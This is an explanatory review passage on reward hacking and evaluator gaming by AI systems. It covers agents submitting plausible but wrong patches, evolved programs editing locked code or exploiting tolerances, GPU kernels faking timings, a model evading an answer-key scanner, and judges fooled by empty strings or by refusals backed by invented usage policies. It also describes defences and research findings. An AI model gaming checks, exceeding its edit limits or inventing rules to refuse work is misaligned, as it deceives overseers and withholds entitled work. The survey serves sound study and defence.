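They also ran two patching agents on the 63 vulnerabilities outside the competition and reviewed the patches that passed all automatic validation. Of these patches, 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) were wrong, and 26 of the 57 (46%) from MultiRetrieval, one of the agents inside Atlantis, were wrong. One patch for the image library libavif stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. Another, for a Java library that unpacks archives, turned relative links between files into absolute ones. For bugs that made a program run forever, the agents often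 added a fixed limit on the number of steps without correcting the loop.

According to Shen and colleagues' summary of this study, 16% to 38% of the patches by Claude Code and Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, were wrong despite passing all automatic validation. The 38% is Claude Code's rate in the manual review, but the 16% comes from the competition's scoring, in which about 6 of Atlantis's 37 counted patches were incorrect. Before submitting those patches, Atlantis had tested them against more crashing inputs and used a language model to judge some of them, so the two rates measure different things. Shellphish, one of the teams that fuzzed its patches, had all 11 of its counted patches accepted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict filtering and partly to which bugs it patched.

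### Repairing a bug that nobody has fixed

Part of PatchBench's validation would work on a new bug. A repair system can run the project's existing tests. It can also generate more crashing inputs from the original one using only the vulnerable program, though some may trigger unrelated bugs. For Codex, testing with all the crashing inputs lowered the pass rate from 97% to 82%.

But the output comparison, like PatchDiff, needs a reference fix, so it can't be used on a new bug. Without the comparison, Codex would have appeared to solve 67.7% of the tasks, but the comparison rejects about one in eight of those patches.

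Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, on inputs that crash neither program. Like the generated tests that UnsatGuided used, this can show when a patch breaks something, but it treats the old behaviour as correct. In mruby, when the first argument was an array, the vulnerable program silently used the wrong argument list. The agent's patch kept that mistake and the developers' patch fixed it, so on that input the comparison would accept the agent's patch and reject the developers'.

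## Program search that exploits a numerical score

In many mathematical and engineering problems, the aim is to do as well as possible, for example by packing the largest circles or writing the fastest program, so there is no pass mark as there is for a security patch. Search systems for these problems use a success check that returns a score, and they build on the highest-scoring programs. A program that games the check can outscore every program that follows the intended rules.

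### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for evolving programs. A language model writes variations on high-scoring programs, and an evaluator runs and scores the new programs.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any language, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours evaluating one program.

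Suppose a mathematician wants a graph with 50 points and as many connecting lines as possible, but no triangles or four-sided loops. FunSearch changes a program that builds the graph, whereas an ordinary search would add and remove lines one at a time. Changing the program helps because many of the best mathematical objects can be described in short code. In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", each program is itself a search method. It receives the best object found so far and a time limit, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. So one slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of objects, which also gives the system many chances to hit a rare fault in the scoring.

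Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. The researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the evaluator instead of solutions.

### Why one false score spreads

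Ishibashi and colleagues warned that a program with an inflated score could take over the population. This could happen quickly in their own system, Vesper, which divides its population into five "islands" of at most five programs each. Since most parents come from the top fifth of an island, a single program can be the parent of most new programs there. After every 50 programs, Vesper copies the best ones to neighbouring islands, so an exploit could reach all five islands within about 200 programs.

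Selection also works against repairs. Suppose a circle-packing program scores ten billion by exploiting a bug, while valid programs score about 2.6. If a later edit removes the exploit and the program packs the circles properly, its score falls to about 2.6, and it ranks below every program that kept the exploit.

Exploits can also spread through the prompt. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, includes the three highest-scoring programs in the language model's prompt along with the parent program. The model can copy an exploit from one of these examples even when the parent contains none.

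A program can exploit an evaluator that fails to enforce a constraint, accepts numbers that are only nearly right, or relies on an object the program itself defined. In some systems, the program can also change code that was supposed to be fixed.

### A cache policy that kept everything

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure caused by a missing constraint. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token. For a long prompt, this *KV cache* can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the tokens the model is least likely to need.

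The researchers used OpenEvolve to search for such policies. Each candidate program scored every token and returned the positions of those to keep. The evaluator ran a language model with the reduced cache on RULER, a set of 13 kinds of task with long prompts, and used the average result as the policy's score. In the final tests, a policy had to discard 88% of the tokens, keeping 491 of 4,096.

The best policies from two of the searches scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 for a model with its full cache. Poudel and colleagues were suspicious, so they checked which tokens the policies had kept and found that both had kept all of them.

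The cause was one missing piece of code. The original program selected its *k* best tokens with this expression:

`np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The first part rearranges the positions so that the *k* highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` then takes those *k*. Suppose five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, have scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and *k* is 2. The first part might return 2, 0, 4, 3, 1, and `[-k:]` would then take 3 and 1. In both searches, the language model dropped `[-k:]`, so the program returned every position.

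The task was to preserve accuracy while keeping few tokens, but the evaluator measured only accuracy and did not check that the program respected the token limit. Poudel and colleagues added an assertion that the number of returned positions equals the number allowed. They also restored the missing code in both policies and retested them, and the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. An existing method, ChunkKV, scored 69.2, and FRC, the policy they eventually published, scored 84.6.

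The missing code probably explains only part of the fall to 27.0. Once a program keeps every token, its token scores no longer affect the result, so selection stops favouring programs that score tokens well. The researchers repaired the finished programs instead of repeating the searches, so the corrected results show how well the two winning policies performed, but not what the searches would have found with the assertion in place.

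The evaluator now also requires the positions to be distinct and within the prompt. It treats any violation as invalid output, so high accuracy can't make up for it. But the rule is looser for policies that keep tokens in chunks, because whole chunks may not add up to the exact limit. As the paper describes it, a policy that kept every token would satisfy this looser rule unless fixed code determined the number of chunks. An upper limit on the number of tokens kept would rule this out.

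### When the search changed locked code

Poudel and colleagues then narrowed the part of the program that the model was supposed to edit. Two comments marked the beginning and end of the scoring formula, and the code that selected the tokens lay outside them. The researchers started three 1,500-iteration searches this way, but only one finished.

At iteration 1,073, the best program in that search scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the tokens, close to FRC's 91.2. The program used the same three signals as FRC with different weights, although the search had started from a very different formula. By iteration 1,264, it had been replaced by a program that scored 95.6, in which the language model had again removed `[-k:]`, this time from code that was meant to be locked.

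The rest of the program was locked only by comments marking the section the model could edit. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not tell the model to stay between these markers, and the software that applied its edits did not check where they fell. Another edit in the same search had cut a data structure outside the markers from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues therefore report the program from iteration 1,073 as the search's result and discard the later, higher-scoring one.

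They propose three changes. The software should reject edits outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code. The prompt should state that the system will discard such edits. The evaluator should check for policies that keep every token. A length check would have caught both failures if it ran in a file the model could not edit.

### Tolerances and redefined objects

Computers usually store decimal numbers approximately, so evaluators often treat two values as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance. Terence Tao, who worked on the AlphaEvolve study, describes one consequence in a 2025 blog post about it. AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four others. The evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices in almost the same spot.

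The trick works because, by the triangle inequality, the distances *AB* and *AC* differ by no more than *BC* for any vertices *A*, *B* and *C*. With a tolerance of one billionth, any vertices less than a billionth apart count as equally far from every other vertex. If the tolerance is smaller, the program only has to move the vertices closer together.

Georgiev and colleagues found a similar problem when the evaluator tested a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10π*x*) passes because it is zero at those points, but it is negative everywhere between them.

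An evaluator can also be wrong about the kind of object it receives. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had invented its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python, a programmer can define a list-like object and choose what number it returns as its length, so an evaluator that relies on that length to count points could receive three points and record a thousand.

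This exploit worked even though AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, because the evaluator ran code belonging to the program's own object. GPT-5 used the same weakness in ImpossibleBench when it built an object that counted as equal to any string. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only plain numbers and lists, or by copying the result into a format that cannot contain code.

### GPU kernels that only look fast

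A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), for example to multiply two matrices. Developers use language models to write faster kernels for AI systems. They score each kernel by its speed, provided its output matches a reference program's. A kernel can get a higher score than it deserves by exploiting flaws in either the timing or the output comparison.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark with 235 kernel-writing tasks, flagged 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The table shows the four most common exploits.

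| Exploit | Submissions | What the evaluator left open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers | 259 (6.4%) | Numerical tolerance |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 (3.3%) | Write access to the timing code |
| Running work where the timer doesn't see it | 100 (2.5%) | Whether all work ends before the clock stops |
| Saving an earlier output and returning it again | 67 (1.6%) | Whether each timed run does the calculation |

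The third exploit relies on the GPU's ability to handle several queues of work, called streams. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) gives an example in which the kernel puts its work in a second stream while the timer waits only for the first, so the timer stops almost at once. If the work has finished by the time the evaluator compares the output, as it may have, the kernel passes the correctness check with a recorded time that is too short.

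Agents also returned objects that did no calculation until the evaluator compared them with the right answer, after timing had ended. As with the redefined list, the evaluator relied on an object supplied by the program.

Lower precision is harder to classify. A kernel that uses 16-bit numbers where the task specifies 32-bit ones may be accurate enough for the AI system that will use it. *SOL-ExecBench* allows the lower precision if the input and output formats are unchanged and the result stays within a strict tolerance. *RealisticTritonBench* tests each kernel inside the complete AI framework, where developers can see whether the whole system runs faster and still gives good enough results.

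Physical limits provide another check on reported speeds. For each task, *SOL-ExecBench* estimates the shortest possible running time as

*T* = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

One of the benchmark's tasks has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the GPU's eight terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, at least 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the estimated lower limit on the run time. If a kernel appears to finish in 0.01 milliseconds, either the measured time or the estimated limit is wrong, and the benchmark's developers investigate. A false time of 0.07 milliseconds would pass this check because it is above the limit. The limit can also be too strict, because it depends only on the sizes of the arrays, and a legitimate kernel may save time when their contents repeat.

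Correctness tests for kernels have also had faults. KernelBench, a widely used earlier benchmark, ran the reference program just before the kernel being tested. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports that the kernel's output could be assigned the same block of memory the reference program had used, which still held the right answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the output would then pass. The developers fixed this by running the kernel first.

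KernelBench also tested kernels on random numbers without varying the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that this overstated the share of correct kernels by 31%. Some of these errors were probably ordinary bugs, such as a kernel that read results from parallel calculations without the necessary safeguard.

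Other programs avoided using their own kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows one that skipped it depending on whether the software was in training mode. The training system now rejects any program that runs no generated kernel in either mode, although a program could pass that test by running a trivial one. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a different kind of AI chip, has a stricter rule that the measured work must come from the submitted kernel, so a program gets no credit for passing the calculation to an existing library.

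Developers can also look for loopholes before they use an evaluator. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one agent attacks the evaluator and another repairs it. For the KernelBench tests, the researchers collected 15 known exploits from public reports, including a post-mortem on Sakana AI's kernel-writing system. Eleven of the exploits targeted the timing and correctness checks instead of the task.

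### Keeping the scorer out of reach

This problem is difficult to solve in *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a language model must improve the scaffold around another AI agent. To diagnose the agent's failures, the model needs to see the agent's transcripts and scores and even the expected answers, all of which it could misuse.

Evo-Bench therefore separates the model that edits the scaffold from the agent that uses it. The editing model can write only to the scaffold and a scratch area. For each evaluation, the agent receives a read-only copy of the scaffold, an empty workspace, and tasks without their answers. The scoring code, the task lists, and the evaluation count stay on the host computer, outside both sandboxes.

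The model gets up to 20 evaluations of the scaffold on 160 visible tasks. Huang and colleagues then freeze the scaffold and test it on 448 other tasks, whose results the model never sees. Any answers the model had copied from the visible tasks into the scaffold would not help on these.

For three of the models, the paper gives the final scaffold's score on both the visible and the hidden tasks. Scores on the hidden tasks were 3.5 to 7.2 points lower on a 100-point scale. The models may have tuned their scaffolds too closely to the visible tasks, but those tasks may also have been slightly easier, and scores for identical scaffolds differed by up to 2.2 points between evaluations.

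Isolation could not stop the agent from finding benchmark answers online, because some tasks require web searches. Evo-Bench scans what the agent retrieves for known answer keys and similar material, and scores any attempt that received it zero. An agent could disguise such material by paraphrasing or encoding it, so another AI system reviews the full transcripts. It found attempts to evade the scanner from only one of the nine models, MiniMax M3. Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the model's result.

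### Rechecking the result exactly

Mathematical searches have an advantage over most software tasks, because the result is often an object that a separate program can check from scratch. The check doesn't depend on how the search found the object or what score it reported.

*RadonBench* (2026), which compares search methods on problems about arrangements of points, works this way. Programs must return points with whole-number coordinates. After a program stops, a fixed evaluator checks that it returned the right number of distinct points, then recalculates the geometric properties that determine the score. A program can return up to 32 arrangements, but its score comes from only one of them, so it can't combine the best properties of several.

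Whole numbers and fractions let the evaluator compare values exactly, with no tolerance to exploit. Two circles with centres (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) and radii *r*₁ and *r*₂ do not overlap if

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² ≥ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)².

A computer can test this without rounding if all the values are fractions. Even tiny tolerances matter when records are close. If an evaluator for 26 circles allowed overlaps of one millionth, and half that at the edges, each radius could grow by half a millionth. The sum of the radii would then grow by 0.000013, which is more than the 0.00001 that separates some leading results for this problem.

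Some objects need irrational coordinates, such as √2, which a fraction can't represent exactly. *Interval arithmetic* handles these by storing a lower and an upper bound for each value and carrying both through the calculation. If two circles must be at least 0.2 apart and the calculated distance lies between 0.19999 and 0.20001, a cautious evaluator rejects the packing, because the true distance might be too small. Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic, with scores based on the worst case. But the polygon problem requires proof that two calculated distances are equal, and intervals alone generally can't prove this, so it takes an algebraic argument.

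Checking individual objects also can't prove a result for infinitely many cases. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), by mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, stresses that the system does not prove theorems and that people still have to turn a pattern in the test cases into a general proof.

Georgiev and colleagues did some of this work with other AI systems. One problem was to find small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite grid whose coordinates wrap around after a prime number *p*. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a reasoning system, derived a formula for its size:

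(2*p*³ + 7*p*² − 1) / 8.

For *p* = 5, this gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, which matches a direct count. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. This made an error unlikely but did not rule one out, so they had a third system, AlphaProof, write a proof that the proof checker Lean could verify. In four dimensions, the argument was too difficult for AlphaProof and gave no exact formula to compare with the counts, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

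### Review by a second model

When no program can check everything that matters, developers may ask a language model to look for exploits. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, a critique agent checked each experiment before it began for weaknesses that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. The researchers found it effective against common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during the search. One mathematician said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study did not compare experiments with and without the agent, so it can't show how many exploits the agent prevented. Users often ran a short experiment first, fixed whatever the system had exploited, and then started a search lasting several days.

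After each program in Vesper's search receives a score, a second model, based on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, reviews the code and classifies it as either solving the problem or exploiting the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.6358.

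Each setting in the table had a budget of 40 million tokens and two runs. "History" means that the agent writing the programs could consult a database of earlier attempts. "Raw best" is the highest score the system accepted, and "valid best" leaves out impossible scores.

| Model writing the programs | Review | History | Raw best | Valid best | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63110 | 16.6% |
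| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.61232 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | No | 2.62721 | 2.62721 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | No | 2.63586 | 2.63586 | – |

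The stronger model's highest score without review was therefore meaningless. The table shows no gain from review in this model's best valid score, although the paper concludes that review also improved its search. In the runs without history, the best valid score was 2.63599 whether or not review was used, and in the runs with history it was lower with review. Review used some of the token budget, so Vesper produced about a quarter fewer programs with the stronger model.

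These results seem to conflict with the warning that an inflated score can ruin the rest of a search. The problem may have been too easy for the damage to show. Vesper with GPT-5.2-Codex matched AlphaEvolve after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of its budget, so it may have found its best packings before an exploit took over the search.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The evidence comes from two models on one task, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone checked the reviewer's decisions. The weaker model's exploit rate of zero is plausible, since its raw scores stayed below 2.636 even without review. But the stronger model's rates depend on what the reviewer counted as an exploit. For example, a program that prints a known packing might count, even though the packing is valid.

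For this problem, the evaluator could have caught the absurd scores with a short calculation and no second model. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's area of 1, so the sum of the squared radii is at most 1/π. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the 26 radii is at most √(26/π), about 2.88. The researchers used a similar cutoff of 3 to remove impossible scores after the runs. If the evaluator had applied this cutoff during the search, along with an exact test for overlaps and for circles outside the square, no invalid packing could have become a parent.

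## Language-model judges and rubrics as success checks

A program can check whether circles overlap, but not whether an essay is persuasive or a research plan would work. For tasks like these, developers often use a judge as the success check. In *selection*, the judge picks the best of several finished answers, and the model that wrote them stays the same. In *training*, usually by reinforcement learning, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards that change the model so it produces more answers like those the judge accepted. The judge's mistakes matter more in training, because each time a wrongly accepted answer earns a reward, the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

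### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest method is to show the judge a task and an answer and ask for a score. The judge can accept bad answers when it rewards something other than quality, such as length, a confident tone or a claim that the answer is good. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Llama model against a judge that gave scores from 0 to 9. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then assess its own refusal as appropriate. This also fooled stronger judges. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The researchers had already added a rule to the judge's instructions to deter answers written just to score well.

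A judge can also compare two answers and choose the better one, so it doesn't need a consistent scoring scale. But an answer can win even if both answers are wrong.

A *rubric* divides the task into items that the judge marks separately. If item *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *z*ₖ is 1 when the judge marks it satisfied and 0 otherwise, a typical score is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*z*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and one point for each of five minor facts. An answer that includes all five facts but doesn't mention calling an ambulance scores 5/10, the same as one that only tells the patient to call. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a model can learn to make up for a missed critical item with easier ones. A rubric can instead group items so that an answer earns points only if it satisfies the whole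 group. A false accept can also occur because the judge credits an item the answer doesn't satisfy, or because the rubric omits something important.

The way developers prompt a judge affects its errors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a small judge was more lenient when it marked all the items in one call than when it marked them one at a time. Training with judges that gave a verdict before explaining it usually produced better models than training with judges that explained first, possibly because a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead to a wrong verdict.

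### Meaningless strings that pass

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a more basic fault when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had begun to answer questions with only a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these answers, although it was given the correct ones for comparison.

The researchers then tested ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of mathematical and general questions. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the string in place of a real response, so it was wrong whenever it accepted one. The table shows the average false-accept rate for some of the judges, and the highest rate for a single string on a single set.

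| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how often it accepted the strings. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 versus 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it accepted the strings more than four times as often.

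Some simple remedies were unreliable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked well for mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero, presumably because the judge could then only compare the string with the reference. On one set of general questions, it cut the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see such questions to mark the answers.

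Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, using 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 fragments labelled wrong, each the first sentence of a model-written solution. This judge accepted the strings 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with people was 0.90. The fragments did not include any of the ten test strings, so the judge had learned to reject more than the phrases it was trained on. But most of the improvement came from ordinary judge training, since the same model trained without the fragments accepted only 1.1%. The fragments mainly helped with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These tests don't show how the judge would handle a detailed but wrong argument.

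*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a similar remedy in training. Models trained against adversarially trained scorers drifted less from their original behaviour, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. These results suggest that the models gamed their scorers less, though the evidence depends on another judge.

### Which flaws training finds

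A flaw in a judge does harm only if the model writes something that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether developers can predict before training which flaw a model will exploit first.

They collected 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone "{", random characters, "Thought process:", a fake system message ordering approval, and claims that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer or that theorems could prove it. They measured how often seven judges accepted an example of each kind on 471 mathematics problems, again with reference answers. The judges had very different weaknesses. xVerify, a small model built to check answers, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of them but rarely accepted the other strings.

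A pattern can earn a reward only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewards per step at the start of training, which the paper calls *exposure*, is

exposure = 256 × (share of answers with the pattern) × (judge's false-accept rate).

The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three control runs without intervention led to no exploitation. The researchers therefore mixed the patterns into a short round of preliminary training, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. By rotating these amounts, they could change how often the model wrote a pattern without changing the judge.

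A pattern counted as exploited if the share of wrong answers that fit it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-accept rate in only six of those runs, and was the pattern the model wrote most often in only two. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, the model exploited only four of the 14 patterns.

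In those 24 runs, the false-accept rate alone still ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure helped most in predicting which flaw the model would exploit first when a judge had several serious ones.

The patterns made up about a quarter of the preliminary training examples in the main runs, which is far from normal practice. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictors. The table shows one run from each of the three setups, and the second run of each had the same winner.

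| Judge | Pattern | Share of answers | False-accept rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim about algorithms | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| | Claim about theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim about theorems | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
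| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure predicted only which exploit came first. In three of the four runs with the first two setups, the other pattern later became dominant. Once most answers contain the first exploit, another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the first.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards each according to how far it stands above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted answer gets a relative reward of

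√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

This value is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in eight and about 0.7 when it accepts five. Most honest attempts fail on a hard problem, so the value is much higher there for an exploit that passes.

In four runs, the researchers also tried blocking one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Before training, they correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four. In the two runs where they blocked the previously exploited pattern, exploitation began with a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

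A more accurate judge was not always safer. Averaged over right and wrong answers, R1-Distill-Verifier classified 97.9% of the judged model's ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the verifier's base model. But on hard problems, the judged model exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the verifier's base model in only one, because R1-Distill-Verifier accepted the empty strings more often.

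These results also help distinguish the risk in selection from the risk in training. At the original rate of 19 in 174,760, a set of 16 candidates would contain one of the patterns about 0.2% of the time. A training run with 76,800 answers would contain about eight, and each one that the judge rewarded would make the model more likely to produce another. Eight was too few for the small model in this study, but the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw suggests that other models can find such strings without deliberate seeding. The study covers only one model, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that the researchers already knew. Wang, Hao and colleagues study a similar question for rubrics in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They plant known biases in judges and compare how easily models discover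 and exploit each one.

### Gaming a rubric

A model scored with a rubric can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers using the same rubrics.

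Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited items that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. These figures probably understate the judges' errors, because an item counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it.

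The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, an item required several things and the answer included only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

Using a better judge in training did not fix the problems with the rubrics. After training in medicine with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a panel of models using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

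The rubrics' contents offer a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It's easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way it could go wrong. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by retraining the model with different rubrics, and they did not have people compare the trained and untrained models' answers.

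Other papers propose changing the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faults in them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model has no fixed list to satisfy.

### Research plans that experts preferred

Training against a rubric can also improve work as judged by human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. Another model extracted research goals and ten rubric items per goal from published papers. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans against the rubric, which the model writing the plans did not have.

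The researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They usually found the trained model's plans sounder and more likely to produce good results. But they preferred them for clarity in only 44% of comparisons and for feasibility in 36%, because the plans had become more complicated. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are expert predictions of how well they would work.

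Several precautions may explain why this training went better than the medical and science training. The researchers capped plans at 750 words. For each rubric item, the judge also checked for general faults, such as overlooked flaws or wasted effort, and gave credit only if it found none. It had to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it, which made it stricter. After about 120 training steps, the judge's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers used the version from step 100. They didn't test how much each precaution contributed to the experts' preference.

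In a test with a smaller model, giving the judge a reference solution as well as the rubric raised the share of satisfied items, as marked by Claude, from 20.0% to 21.7%. The gain was small, but the rubric already contained much of what a reference would provide.

### Panels and independent answers

Another possible repair is to use several judges, since a single judge can come to accept more wrong answers during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics, using the model as its own judge and no reference answers. The setup suppressed the model's reasoning when it wrote answers, so that it often made mistakes. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. When the model could reason and was usually right, the gap was much smaller because there were fewer wrong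 answers to accept.

A panel of models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, offered limited protection. Even when all three had to agree, they accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. When the panel was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often.

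Making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate reduced the false-accept rate to 1.2%. An instruction to recompute the answer had left the rate at 72%. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. It solved 93% of these problems, so its false-accept rate should be at most 7%.

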